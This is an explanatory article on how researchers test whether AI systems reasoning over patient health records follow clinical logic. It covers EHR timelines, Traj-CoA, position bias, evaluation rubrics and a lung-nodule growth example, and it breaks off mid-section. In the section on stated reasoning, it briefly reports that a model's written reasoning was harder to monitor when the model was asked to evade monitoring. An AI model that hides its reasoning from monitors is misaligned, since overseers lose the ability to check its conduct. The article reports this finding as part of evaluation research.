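# Whether AI systems that reason about patient trajectories follow clinical logic, and how this is tested

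## What are patient trajectories, and which AI systems reason about them?

A patient trajectory is the dated sequence of a patient's diagnoses, tests, treatments and clinical notes, which hospitals and clinics store in an electronic health record (EHR). Over roughly the past decade, researchers have built AI systems that use years of a patient's record to predict an illness, summarise the history or advise on what to do next. Many of these systems predict well, but accurate predictions don't show that a system uses the patient's evidence, and its timing, in ways that competent clinicians would accept as sound. Using evidence in this way is called clinically aligned reasoning. It is harder to test than accuracy, partly because the records are messy and partly because some of the systems write no explanation.

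### What a record contains

*TIMER* (Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) describes an EHR as a mix of structured data (diagnosis codes, medications, laboratory results), free-text notes, demographic details and the dates of visits. A diagnosis code is a short label from a standard list, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes.

To feed all this to a computer, researchers usually flatten it into one timeline. Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *Context Clues*, write each event as a timestamp, a medical code and an optional value, and sort the events by time. A slightly looser form, (time, type, content), leaves room for notes as well. An invented patient might look like this:

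- (2019-03-04, diagnosis, type 2 diabetes)
- (2019-03-04, medication, metformin started)
- (2023-06-12, lab result, kidney filtration rate 27, low)
- (2023-06-14, medication, metformin stopped)
- (2023-11-02, note, "Diabetes, on metformin. Persistent cough. Chest CT ordered.")

Even a five-line record needs some interpretation. The doctor presumably stopped metformin because of the kidney result two days earlier, since the drug is unsafe when the kidneys filter this poorly, but no entry gives the reason. The final note still lists metformin, probably because its author copied a sentence from an older note. The record also has no entries for more than four years between the prescription and the kidney test, when the patient may have been well or may have gone to another hospital.

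A laboratory may take days to report on a blood sample, so a model given the result on the day the sample was taken has information that no clinician had then. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) therefore recommends that each event carry both the time it refers to and the time the information became available. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) do this in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, a model from the EHR vendor Epic Systems, by entering a laboratory test twice, once when staff collect the sample and again when the result arrives.

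### Why records are hard to read

Real records are much longer than five lines. In the data that Wornow and colleagues took from one academic medical centre, the average patient had 1,364 events, only 237 of them distinct. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) gives the best count for notes, based on 104 million notes on nearly two million patients of a single health system, Penn Medicine. The median patient had 4,285 words of notes, the mean was 16,826, and the longest record had 6.6 million. This skew is a problem because the sickest patients, for whom hospitals most want predictions, tend to have the longest records.

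About half of that text is repetition. Steinkamp and colleagues marked a passage as duplicate if a run of ten words had already appeared in the same patient's notes, and 50.1% of all words qualified. The share rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. This method misses paraphrased repetition, so the true figure is likely higher, though it might differ in a health system with fewer trainees. Copying is often a sensible way for busy clinicians to keep important facts visible, but it also spreads mistakes and makes old facts look recent. Structured data has the same problem because billing practices lead clinicians to enter the same diagnosis at visit after visit.

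Patient records also differ from ordinary prose in that the next event may come seconds or years later, while the next word is always one position away. Wornow and colleagues ranked patients by how irregular their timelines were and compared Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). Scores were 14% worse for the patients with the most irregular timelines than for those with the least. Patients with irregular timelines may also be sicker and harder to predict, so this figure does not isolate the effect of timing. The models were also tiny by the standards of late 2026, with 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

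Missing data can also make a patient's trajectory ambiguous. Nagarathnam and colleagues point out that health systems consistently record deaths in their own facilities but may miss deaths at home. When a patient's entries stop with no recorded death, the researchers' method fills the remaining time with empty six-month blocks. These blocks mean only that the health system has no data for that period, so the patient could be healthy, dead or living in another state.

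### Three kinds of system

Sequence models trained on medical codes treat a patient's record like text, with clinical events as the words. Curiosity-0826-4B, one of the newest, has 4.3 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 14,704 tokens, the units a model reads and generates. Low-dose aspirin becomes three tokens. A numeric blood result becomes two, one for the test and one for which of 30 ranges the value falls in. The model is trained to predict the next token, using data from Epic Cosmos, a collection of records on more than 300 million patients. To estimate a risk, researchers give the model a patient's history and have it generate many possible continuations. The share that contain a new asthma diagnosis, for example, can serve as the probability of asthma.

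Older models of this kind include BEHRT and Med-BERT, which could process only 512 tokens, and ETHOS, which also simulates future timelines. Delphi-2M covers the course of more than 1,000 diseases. Wornow and colleagues used such models differently, fitting a simple classifier to a model's internal numerical summary of each patient. In either case, the output is codes or numbers, with no written justification.

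A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can instead take the record as text. Researchers typically write out the visits in date order, tag each date, and add a question. This lets the model use the notes, and the question can be almost anything. Cui and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer patient who started chemotherapy in January 2020, switched to a targeted drug in May after genetic testing found a mutation, and was back on the original chemotherapy in 2022. The reason for the return is in an entry from September 2021, when the tumour had become resistant and was growing again. A model that attends only to the beginning and end of the record will miss it. Cui and colleagues saw three typical errors in the language models they tested: including history from outside the period in question, misdescribing trends, and mixing up the order of events.

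Other researchers divide the work among several agents, which are copies of a language model with separate instructions. In *Traj-CoA* (2025), a system for predicting lung cancer risk, the first agent summarizes the earliest part of the record. The next agent receives that summary along with the following part, and the process repeats until a final agent answers. This keeps each agent's input short, but an early agent must choose what to include before any agent has processed the later parts, and whatever it leaves out may be lost.

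### When the relevant fact sits in the middle

The argument for splitting records up rests largely on a weakness of language models called "lost in the middle". Around 2023, researchers found that models answered less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long input than when it was near either end.

Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, looked for the effect in real patient records. Basu took questions that clinicians had written about their patients, located each reference answer on the patient's timeline, and compared accuracy across ten equal stretches of the record. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, for answers 20–30% of the way through the record and lowest, at 37.6%, for those 70–80% of the way through. This gap of 21.9 percentage points overstates the effect, because it compares the best stretch with the worst, and the worst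 is not really in the middle. Average accuracy was 43.2% for the central part of the record (30–70%) and 45.2% outside it, a gap of 2.0 points. Basu also did not move the facts within the records, so accuracy at different positions was measured on different questions. The models tested were GPT-4-32k, Vicuna and MPT, which all date from 2023 and are several generations behind current ones.

Newer models are much better at finding information wherever it appears in a long input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved one relevant document through a stack of 20 and measured the gap between a model's scores at its best and worst positions. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, which is no longer a leading model. Position had almost no effect on models that write out extended reasoning before answering.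 Twenty documents is a fairly small test, but Google's *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions just as well when the answer was in the middle of the input, even near the model's input limit. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.3% on a retrieval test with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

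The position of the question can also matter. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the question, rather than the evidence, in the middle of the input. With solved maths problems as padding, at 64,000 tokens, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash scored 88 points lower than when the question was at the end. Its successor MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 4. With unanswered questions as padding, all four of the newer models in the study lost between 16 and 56 points. Each condition had only 50 questions, so these figures are rough. In shorter inputs of 8,000 tokens, repeating the question at the end brought every model back to within 4 points of its normal accuracy.

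None of these retests used patient records. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) did, with older open models, and found that Llama-3.1-70B slipped only from 96.4% on the shortest quarter of records to 93.8% on the longest. Llama-Poro-2-70B collapsed from 92.6% to 6.2%, because the longest records overran the input it supports. (The patients and questions also differed between quarters, so length alone may not explain the smaller declines.)

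Reasoning about a patient's trajectory takes more than finding a fact. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of presenting a patient's history to four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Supplying more history did not reliably improve the answers; how the researchers selected and presented the evidence mattered more. Supplying only the recent history gave the worst results as the relevant evidence became more distant. The strongest models now seem to have more difficulty with completeness than with accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists an accuracy of 98.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol on a test of reasoning over long medical records. It lists a score of 61.1% for one of the models tested when a response must also be complete and contain no claim that contradicts the record.

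### Stated and implied reasoning

A language model's stated reasoning is the explanation it writes for its answer, and a chain of thought is step-by-step text that it writes before answering. Li and colleagues prompted models to write a chain of thought by adding "Let's think step by step", which made almost all of them less sensitive to the order of multiple-choice options. Writing this text can therefore change the answer, but the text may not be a true account of how the model reached it. Future models may also write less reasoning for people to examine. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its written reasoning was harder to monitor in tests that asked it to evade monitoring.

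A model such as Curiosity-0826-4B doesn't write out its reasoning, so researchers have to work out its implied reasoning, which is what its behaviour or internal weights suggest it relied on. For example, they might delete the kidney result from the invented record above and check whether the predicted risk of kidney failure changes. The same approach works on language models, and the results can contradict the reasoning those models write.

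### How researchers score the answers

The usual score for predictions is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Suppose a model gives risks of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients who later develop a disease, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who stay healthy. It ranks the ill patient higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Curiosity-0826-4B scores 0.742–0.785 for new asthma diagnoses in children and 0.821–0.942 for deaths among adults in various care settings. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every risk in the example would change the probabilities but not the score.

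Someone has to read free-text answers to grade them. Paying clinicians to do this is expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Basu gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the question, the reference evidence and the response, and asked it for a yes or no on whether the response was correct.

To see whether two graders agree, human or machine, researchers often report kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

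kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 90% of items "correct" and agree on 90% of items. If both marked items at random in those proportions, they would agree on "correct" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and on "incorrect" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for a total of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each rater had marked half the items "correct", chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

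Basu had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeat the grading, and reports a kappa of 0.767 for the one method whose answers varied enough in quality to make the figure meaningful. That is decent agreement between two models from the same company, but the kappa doesn't measure how well either agrees with a clinician.

### Why a correct prediction does not show sound reasoning

If a model correctly predicts that the invented patient will develop lung cancer within a year, it may have connected the persistent cough with other signs of disease. Or it may have learned that people whose doctors order a chest CT receive this diagnosis more often than other people do. This shortcut would produce a good AUROC, but the prediction would be nearly useless to the doctor who ordered the scan, because it would mostly reflect that doctor's own suspicion.

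Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, treat this as a general hazard of learning from records of routine care, because a model can confuse patterns in clinicians' decisions with the course of the disease. This confusion becomes dangerous once the system gives advice. Their review cites work on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which good prediction did not guarantee safe treatment recommendations. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, similarly argue that high accuracy on past cases does not establish that a tool is useful for diagnosing new ones.

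A similar problem arises in question answering. In one of Basu's experiments, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions using sentences that a filter had picked out of each record. For 52 questions, none of the selected sentences shared even one longer word with the reference answer, yet the judge marked a quarter of the responses correct. The record may have held the fact in other words, the model may have guessed well, or the judge may have been lenient, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

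## What would it mean for a model's reasoning over time to match clinical logic?

*Traj-CoA* credits its lung cancer system, in which agents pass summaries down a chain, with "clinically aligned temporal reasoning". That claim is hard to test without requirements specific enough for a model to fail. Testers also have to decide whose logic counts, because medical knowledge, doctors' habits and patients' interests sometimes lead to different answers.

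### Nine requirements

Nine requirements cover most of what a clinician would check. Each can become a question about the invented patient with diabetes, sometimes after adding an entry to the record:

| Requirement | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Correct order | Did the low kidney result come before or after the doctor stopped metformin? (Two days before.) |
| Correct intervals | How long was the patient on metformin? (About four years and three months.) |
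| Recognition of trends | Add earlier kidney results of 58 and 41. Does the model notice the steady decline? |
| Supersession | Is the patient on metformin now? (No, despite the November note.) |
| Sensible weighting of recent and old events | Add a severe penicillin allergy from 2009. Does the model mention it when asked to choose an antibiotic? |
| Belief updating | Add a clear chest CT. Does the model lower its probability of lung cancer by a sensible amount? |
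| Linking treatment to response | Add blood sugar results from before and after March 2019. Does the model connect the change to metformin? |
| No use of later information | Ask for the cancer risk as of 1 November 2023. Does the model use the cough noted the next day? |
| Uncertainty that fits the evidence | Was the patient well between 2019 and 2023? (The record doesn't show this.) |

Akinrele and colleagues similarly want a system to connect evidence across time to make sense of disease progression, recurring symptoms, treatment changes and earlier decisions. A system can work out order and intervals mostly by reading dates and subtracting them, but the other requirements take more judgement.

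Supersession means that a later entry replaces an earlier one rather than adding to it. Giving more recent notes precedence over older information is a reasonable default, and one of the prompts in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) uses this rule. But it gives the wrong answer for the diabetes patient, whose newest entry is the outdated line about metformin.

A model also needs to treat outdated, mistaken and conflicting entries differently. The patient took metformin for four years, so the drug belongs in the history even though it is no longer current. A weight of 700 kg that a nurse corrects to 70 kg the next day was never true, and the model should ignore it. If two medication lists disagree and nothing settles which is right, someone needs to ask the patient. Pissarra and Souza (2026) argue in *Generated Context versus Governed State* that clinical AI needs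 explicit rules for telling a correction from a contradiction, and that a correction should enter the record as a new item linked to the old one. Both work for MyndwareMed, which builds this kind of software, and their paper contains no experiments.

Weighting is difficult because facts lose relevance at different rates. A ten-year-old blood pressure reading is nearly useless today, but an allergy recorded at the same time may still be dangerous. Traj-CoA found that early events tended to disappear as one agent after another rewrote the summary, so it added a separate memory of dated events and told the agents to store anything that might matter.

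Linking a treatment to a response requires getting the order of events right and considering other causes. If a patient's blood sugar began to fall before the first metformin tablet, the drug didn't start the fall. If it fell after the patient started metformin, the drug is a likely explanation, but the patient may also have changed their diet.

The ban on later information needs two clocks, and Pissarra and Souza give a neat notation for them. Let *t* be the time at which something was true of the patient and τ (tau) the time at which someone is making a judgement. The judgement is then a probability:

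b_τ(x_t) = P(patient was in state x at time t | all evidence and treatments known by time τ)

Suppose a hospital treats a patient in January and its discharge letter reaches the family doctor in February. The doctor can then revise their view of the patient's condition in January, but a test of the doctor's January decision must exclude the letter. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) applies this rule to the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, at two Chinese hospitals. The researchers ordered each record by when information became available, divided it into six phases from work-up to follow-up, and withheld later pathology, staging, treatments and outcomes from the earlier phases.

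### A nodule that grows from 6 mm to 8 mm

A lung nodule is a small, roughly round spot on a scan. Most are harmless, but some are early cancers. Growth is one of the main ways to tell them apart, and *The Winner and still champion* (2024) notes that change in size is part of virtually every protocol for managing nodules.

Take a solid nodule that measures 6 mm on one CT scan and 8 mm on the next. If it is a sphere, its volume depends on the cube of its diameter, so it has grown by a factor of (8/6)³, or about 2.37 (from 113 to 268 cubic millimetres). Clinicians usually express growth as a volume doubling time. *Lung nodule malignancy classification with associated pulmonary fibrosis* gives the formula, which assumes that the nodule grows exponentially:

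doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 / ln(later volume / earlier volume)

With scans one year apart, this is 365 × 0.693 / 0.863, or about 293 days. With scans three years apart, it is about 880 days.

The usual reference in the UK is the British Thoracic Society's guideline, BTS (2015), which is still the version on the society's website. For solid nodules under surveillance, its advice depends on the doubling time:

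- Under 400 days: offer further investigation, such as a biopsy, more imaging or surgery.
- 400 to 600 days: consider yearly scans or a biopsy, depending on the patient's preference.
- Over 600 days: consider discharge or further scans, depending on preference, fitness and age.

Both patients have the same two measurements, but the one whose scans were a year apart needs further investigation, while the one whose scans were three years apart may need only another scan, or nothing. The nodule therefore suits an evidence edit, a controlled change to the record to see whether the answer changes. A tester can keep both measurements, move one date, and compare the model's advice before and after. A model that recommends a biopsy either way is probably responding to the word "grew" and not using the time between scans.

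A simulation study, *Translating potential improvement in the precision and accuracy of lung nodule measurements*, simplifies the guideline into fixed rules. A doubling time of 400 days or less at any scan leads to "definitive management", and one of more than 600 days at one year leads to discharge. Answers are easy to score against such rules, but the full guideline leaves more to judgement. It also advises investigation for nodules with "clear growth" and treats a 25% increase in volume as significant. The three-year nodule has grown by 137%, so a cautious doctor could also defend investigating it. A fair test would accept that answer if the reasons were sound.

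The three-year gap between scans is also odd. Under the guideline, a 6 mm nodule should have had a repeat scan after three months and another after a year, so this patient either missed follow-up or had scans elsewhere. The doubling time of 880 days is an average over the whole gap. The nodule might have stayed at 6 mm for two years and grown only in the third, in which case its recent doubling time would be 293 days. A good answer would include a request for any scans taken in between.

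Small measurement errors can also change the result. If the first scan showed the nodule as half a millimetre too small and the second as half a millimetre too large, the true growth was from 6.5 to 7.5 mm. Over one year, that is a doubling time of about 589 days, well past the 400-day threshold. The criterion also depends on the type of nodule. If a pure ground-glass nodule (a hazy one with no solid part) grows by 2 mm or more, the guideline advises considering treatment or repeating the scan within six months.

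Even a fast doubling time is not enough to diagnose cancer. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, written for Australia's national screening programme, cites results from NELSON, a large lung cancer screening trial. The probability of cancer was 9.9% with a doubling time of 400 days or less, 4% at 400 to 600 days and 0.8% above that. A model that calls the one-year nodule "cancer" is therefore overconfident, even if it gives the right advice. The paper also mentions many reports of cancers with doubling times much longer than 400 days, so a model shouldn't call the three-year nodule "benign" either.

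The same example shows how a model should update its beliefs. In *Determination of the optimum definition of growth evaluation for indeterminate pulmonary nodules*, researchers followed 115 nodules, 26 of them cancers. A doubling-time threshold of 600 days caught 61.5% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the other nodules. A doubling time below the threshold multiplies the odds of cancer by about 5 (0.615 / 0.124), and one above it multiplies them by about 0.44 (0.385 / 0.876). If a doctor put the chance of cancer at 5% before the second scan, it should rise to about 21% with fast growth and fall to about 2% with slow growth. These multipliers are rough because there were only 26 cancers, but a model that raised its estimate from 5% to 90%, or didn't change it at all, would clearly be wrong.

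### Medical knowledge, usual practice and patient benefit

So far the guideline has served as the standard for clinical logic, but a tester could compare a model with any of three standards. The first is medical knowledge, or what research and guidelines support. The second is usual practice, or what clinicians do, which is what records mostly contain. The third is patient benefit, or what leads to longer or better lives.

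The standards often agree, but they can conflict even for a single nodule. For example, an 86-year-old woman with severe heart failure might have a solid nodule that grew from 6 mm to 8 mm in one year. Based on doubling time alone, clinicians should offer her further investigation.

Usual practice may be quite different. NHS Scotland complains that radiologists use two sets of guidelines, from the British Thoracic Society and the Fleischner Society, and often write "follow up as per guidelines" without saying which. It says this causes confusion, with some patients getting too many scans and others too few. Suppose the woman's family doctor receives a report like this and books no follow-up.

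A third option, leaving the nodule alone, may help her most. A biopsy can collapse a lung, her heart might not survive surgery, and she may die of heart failure long before a small cancer causes any trouble. She and her doctor might well choose this option after discussing the risks. Unlike forgetting the appointment, that decision would be good care, but the two would look the same in her record because neither leaves a follow-up scan.

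A model that predicts "no further scan" for this woman matches usual practice, fails a simple test based on the guideline's thresholds, and may or may not have served her well. The choice of standard is especially important for sequence models like Curiosity-0826-4B. Many of the entries they learn to predict are clinicians' decisions, so they learn usual practice along with its mistakes.

Medical sources can disagree on how to interpret the same growth rate. *Lung nodule malignancy classification with associated pulmonary fibrosis* classified nodules as malignant if their doubling time was below 500 days, to avoid too many false alarms. A nodule with a doubling time of 450 days would count as malignant in that study, while the British Thoracic Society would suggest yearly scans or a biopsy.

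### Why medicine has no agreed definition of clinical reasoning

Medical education researchers have studied clinical reasoning for decades but haven't agreed on a definition that testers could borrow. Young, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions*, reviewed 625 papers and found 110 other terms for the idea, from "diagnostic acumen" to "pattern recognition". They could agree on how to categorise only 65 of the terms.

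The reviewers also disagreed about which papers belonged in the review. When pairs of them independently checked a sample, agreement ranged from 14% to 71%. The team stopped, and each member wrote down a personal definition of clinical reasoning. Young, Thomas and colleagues (2018) report in *Drawing boundaries* that these definitions differed as well. They suggest this is because researchers work with different "boundary conditions", meaning different assumptions about where a theory applies.

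Some of the disagreement is about whether reasoning is a process, as tests of how someone gathers information treat it, or a result, as tests of diagnostic accuracy do. Researchers also disagree about where reasoning happens. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* (Gordon, Rencic and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a researcher who studies how a clinician's mind handles an ambiguous case with one who studies how an angry patient affects the diagnosis.

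The professions also use different terms. *A scoping review of clinical reasoning research with Asian healthcare professionals* notes that medical papers tend to use "clinical reasoning" where nursing papers use "critical thinking". Gordon and colleagues found that "judgment" in surgery can mean respect for tissue, which researchers measure by the force a surgeon applies. A definition broad enough to cover all of this would be too vague to test anyone against. Gordon and colleagues don't think there is one correct definition and advise researchers to state exactly what they are assessing.

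*Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, distinguishes the outcome of reasoning from the logic that leads to it, and finds that most work looks only at the outcome. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a plan for a study that has not yet reported results, proposes scoring the steps a model writes down instead. It describes clinical reasoning as running from gathering data, through diagnosis and planning, to reflecting on one's own thinking. None of these stages is specifically about change over time.

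### A definition and a rubric for reasoning over records

In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) put time at the centre of their definition of clinical reasoning. They define it as integrating and updating information across time and sources to form, revise and justify a picture of the patient's problem, and to reach defensible decisions about tests and treatment. They intend this definition for long records in which later entries may legitimately replace earlier ones, and don't try to settle the general debate.

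Their review compares existing tests with this definition and finds none that covers all of it. Supersession is one of the gaps. Even the TIMER benchmark of Cui and colleagues, the most direct test of reasoning over time that they found, doesn't explicitly check for it. One person screened the papers for the review and the authors kept no complete search log, so they may have missed a test that explicitly checks for supersession.

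Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, then set out a scoring scheme with seven domains. "Expressed" means that raters judge only the stated reasoning and decisions in a response. The domain for temporal reasoning has four parts, each scored from 1 to 5:

| Part | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal boundary adherence | Ignores dates or uses information from outside the relevant period | One notable violation | Keeps strictly to the period and cites dates |
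| Trend detection | Misses an important trend or gets its direction wrong | Right direction, but no size or clinical meaning | Right direction, with size and significance where the data allow |
| Chronological precision | Events out of order | Minor errors of order | Correct order with explicit dates |
| Trajectory interpretation | Missing or wrong | Right direction but incomplete | Correct, graded and linked to management decisions |

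The domain score is the mean of the parts that apply. The first three parts come mainly from TIMER, and the authors added the fourth.

Suppose a model responds to the three-year nodule: "It grew from 6 mm in March 2022 to 8 mm in March 2025, more than doubling in volume. This is rapid growth and needs an urgent biopsy." The dates, order and size are correct, so a rater might give 5 for each of the first three parts and 1 for the interpretation. The mean would be a fairly high 4.0, even though the response got the main point wrong. A stricter rater might give 3 for trend detection because the response misjudges what the growth means, which would lower the mean to 3.5. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the separate scores alongside any average. They also include a flag for serious safety errors, and a high average can't cancel that flag.

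The temporal domain covers only some of the nine requirements. Belief updating and uncertainty are scored separately, in another domain, and raters score updating only when the case reveals information in stages or otherwise makes a change of belief visible. For several parts of the rubric, raters must judge the response by the information available to the model at the time, not by the eventual diagnosis. None of the four temporal parts covers supersession, although Jiang and colleagues, in their review, call it a defining feature of these records and propose checking for it.

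Jiang and colleagues have also not yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores using the rubric, whether the scores measure clinical reasoning as they define it, or whether the rubric is useful in practice. They note that even trained examiners using a similar tool to assess human trainees reached only fair to good agreement. They warn that a high score is not direct evidence of a model's internal reasoning, its general clinical competence or any benefit to patients.

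## Do the findings a model cites match medical knowledge?

*Traj-CoA* (October 2025) makes the most direct claim that an AI system reasons over time as clinicians do. Its evidence is the events that the system cites for each patient, which the researchers grouped into themes and plotted by date. The themes match well-known risk factors for and signs of lung cancer. This shows that the system cites medically relevant events, but it is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about timing, because a model can name smoking, old age and a cough as reasons for concern without working out what happened when.

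### How the chain of agents works

The system cuts the dated text of a patient's record into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens, keeping every entry with its date. It can take up to 15 chunks, or 120,000 tokens, and drops the middle of any longer record. Roughly a quarter of the records in the test were longer.

Each chunk goes to one worker agent in the chain. Worker *i* receives its instructions (I_W), the previous worker's summary (S_{i−1}), its own chunk (c_i) and the last *k* events in a shared memory (Mem). It writes an updated summary (S_i) and a list of new dated events (E_i), which the system adds to the end of the memory. After the last chunk, number C, a manager agent reads its own instructions (I_M), the final summary and the whole memory, and writes the output O:

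S_i, E_i = W_i(I_W, S_{i−1}, c_i, Mem[−k:])

Mem ← Mem ⊕ E_i

O = Manager(I_M, S_C, Mem)

The symbol ⊕ joins two lists, and *k* is 10 in the prompts. The output contains a risk score from 1 to 10, a short history, a list of events related to lung cancer, and a written justification.

The memory might help in cases like the nodule that grew from 6 mm to 8 mm. Suppose the first scan is in chunk 2 and the second in chunk 11. In between, workers rewrite the summary eight times, and "6 mm nodule, March 2022" could easily become "small nodule" or be dropped. The manager can still find both measurements and their dates in the memory, but worker 11 may not have the first measurement because it receives only the ten latest events.

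### A small test with small differences

The researchers ran the system on MedGemma-27B, an open medical model from Google that is far behind the strongest models of late 2026. They gave it up to five years of each patient's records from one medical centre and asked how likely the patient was to receive a lung cancer diagnosis within a year of a particular chest or abdominal scan. The test had 300 patients: 28 cases, whose diagnoses the researchers checked against a state cancer registry, and 272 controls with no cancer diagnosis. They matched cases and controls on the type and date of the scan, which strengthens the design because the fact that a doctor had ordered a scan was not a clue.

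Traj-CoA had an average AUROC of 0.766 over five runs. The same model scored 0.743 when it received up to 32,000 tokens of the record in a single prompt, and 0.714 with up to 64,000. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, scored 0.763 after training on the diagnosis codes of about 12,000 other patients. Traj-CoA scored 0.748 without its memory.

With 28 cases, none of these gaps means much. Traj-CoA's own score had a standard deviation of 0.019 between runs, and the uncertainty from the choice of patients is about 0.1 in either direction by a standard formula. Comparing methods on the same patients cancels some of that uncertainty, but surely not enough to separate 0.766 from 0.763. A model with no training on the task still matched one trained on thousands of patients, which is impressive, but we can learn little from this result about how the model did it.

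### Turning cited events into themes

To study the reasoning, the researchers took the events from the manager's final lists for the patients with cancer. A second language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sorted each event into one of seven categories, such as diagnoses or laboratory tests. It then proposed the three most common themes in each category and assigned every event to a theme or to "Others".

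The top themes were advanced age, anaemia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease usually caused by smoking), cough, inflammatory markers, lung nodules, pneumonia, lung function, smoking and weight loss. Screening guidelines or published studies link each of these to lung cancer. The events were concentrated in the final year before the prediction, though some were earlier. The researchers concluded that the model uses the whole history and appropriately gives more weight to recent events.

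However, the themes don't include dates. If the model cites the 6 mm nodule and the 8 mm nodule, both count towards "lung nodules", whether the model noticed the growth, missed it or put the scans in the wrong order. The plot of dates shows when the cited events happened, but not how the model interpreted them. Neither analysis tests whether the model understands order, intervals or trends, which are most of what "temporal reasoning" should mean.

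The prompts also make the result less surprising. They instruct every worker to list lung cancer risk factors, symptoms and abnormal results, and to leave out anything irrelevant. A model that follows these instructions at all will produce a list that resembles a textbook description of lung cancer.

### Would the lists look different for healthy patients?

The theme analysis covers only patients who had cancer. The controls had also been scanned, often because something was wrong with them, and many smoked. At the threshold that best balanced missed cancers against false alarms, Traj-CoA flagged about 34 patients in an average run, and only about 12 of them had cancer. It presumably cited smoking, COPD and coughs for many of the other 22.

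Later data, apparently from the same medical centre, suggest how much the themes could overlap. *Traj-Evolve* (Zeng, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 90 cases and 910 controls. The median age was 68 in both groups, so when a model cites "advanced age" for the cases, the description applies equally to the controls. Half of the cases were known current or former smokers, compared with 29% of the controls. But because there were ten times as many controls, 262 of these known current or former smokers had no cancer and 45 did.

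Symptoms also vary in how well they distinguish one disease from another. *Serum and Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid Levels of Cytokines* compares 33 patients with lung cancer and 33 with benign lung disease. Cough was about as common in both groups (88% and 79%), but 70% of the cancer patients had lost weight, compared with 6% of those with benign disease. Both symptoms would pass a check against medical knowledge as signs of lung cancer, but in a lung clinic only weight loss would help much in telling cancer from benign disease.

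The obvious remedy is to repeat the theme analysis on the controls and compare how often each theme appears in the two groups. Medical researchers routinely do this with symptoms. In *Symptoms and signs of lung cancer prior to diagnosis*, Prado, Kessler and colleagues (2023) used health records to compare patients with and without lung cancer. The Traj-CoA researchers cite that study to support their themes. A stronger analysis would compare cases and controls of the same age and smoking history. If the model's lists still differed between the groups in ways a lung specialist would endorse, the model would be picking up more than the obvious risk factors.

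### Did the cited events affect the score?

A model can also cite smoking from general knowledge rather than from the patient's record. MedGemma would surely mention it if someone asked about the causes of lung cancer without supplying a record. To test for this, researchers could give the model records that don't mention smoking and count how often it cites smoking anyway. They could also count how many important findings in each record the model leaves out, which a tally of cited themes doesn't measure.

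Even a finding that the model cites accurately may not have influenced its score. The manager writes its list of events before its score, so the list could shape the score, but the model could equally have based the score on something it never mentions, such as the length of the record. An evidence edit would test this directly by deleting the smoking entries and running the system again to see whether the score falls. Deleting an irrelevant entry, such as a sprained ankle, would show how much scores move by chance. The experiment without the shared memory is a crude version of this test. It suggests that the stored events help on average, but it doesn't show which of them matter for any given patient.

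Traj-Evolve better addresses the concern that the system mostly detects smokers. Zeng, Thompson and colleagues ran Traj-CoA on another model, GPT-OSS-20B, and tested it separately on 835 people who had never smoked. Its AUROC was 0.775, compared with 0.814 in the general test, so the system can rank patients fairly well even when smoking history doesn't distinguish them. However, the never-smokers included only 27 cases, who were older and more often female than the controls, so age and sex may explain part of the result. I would still give this test more weight than the variety of themes.

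### Are recent events more important, or just more numerous?

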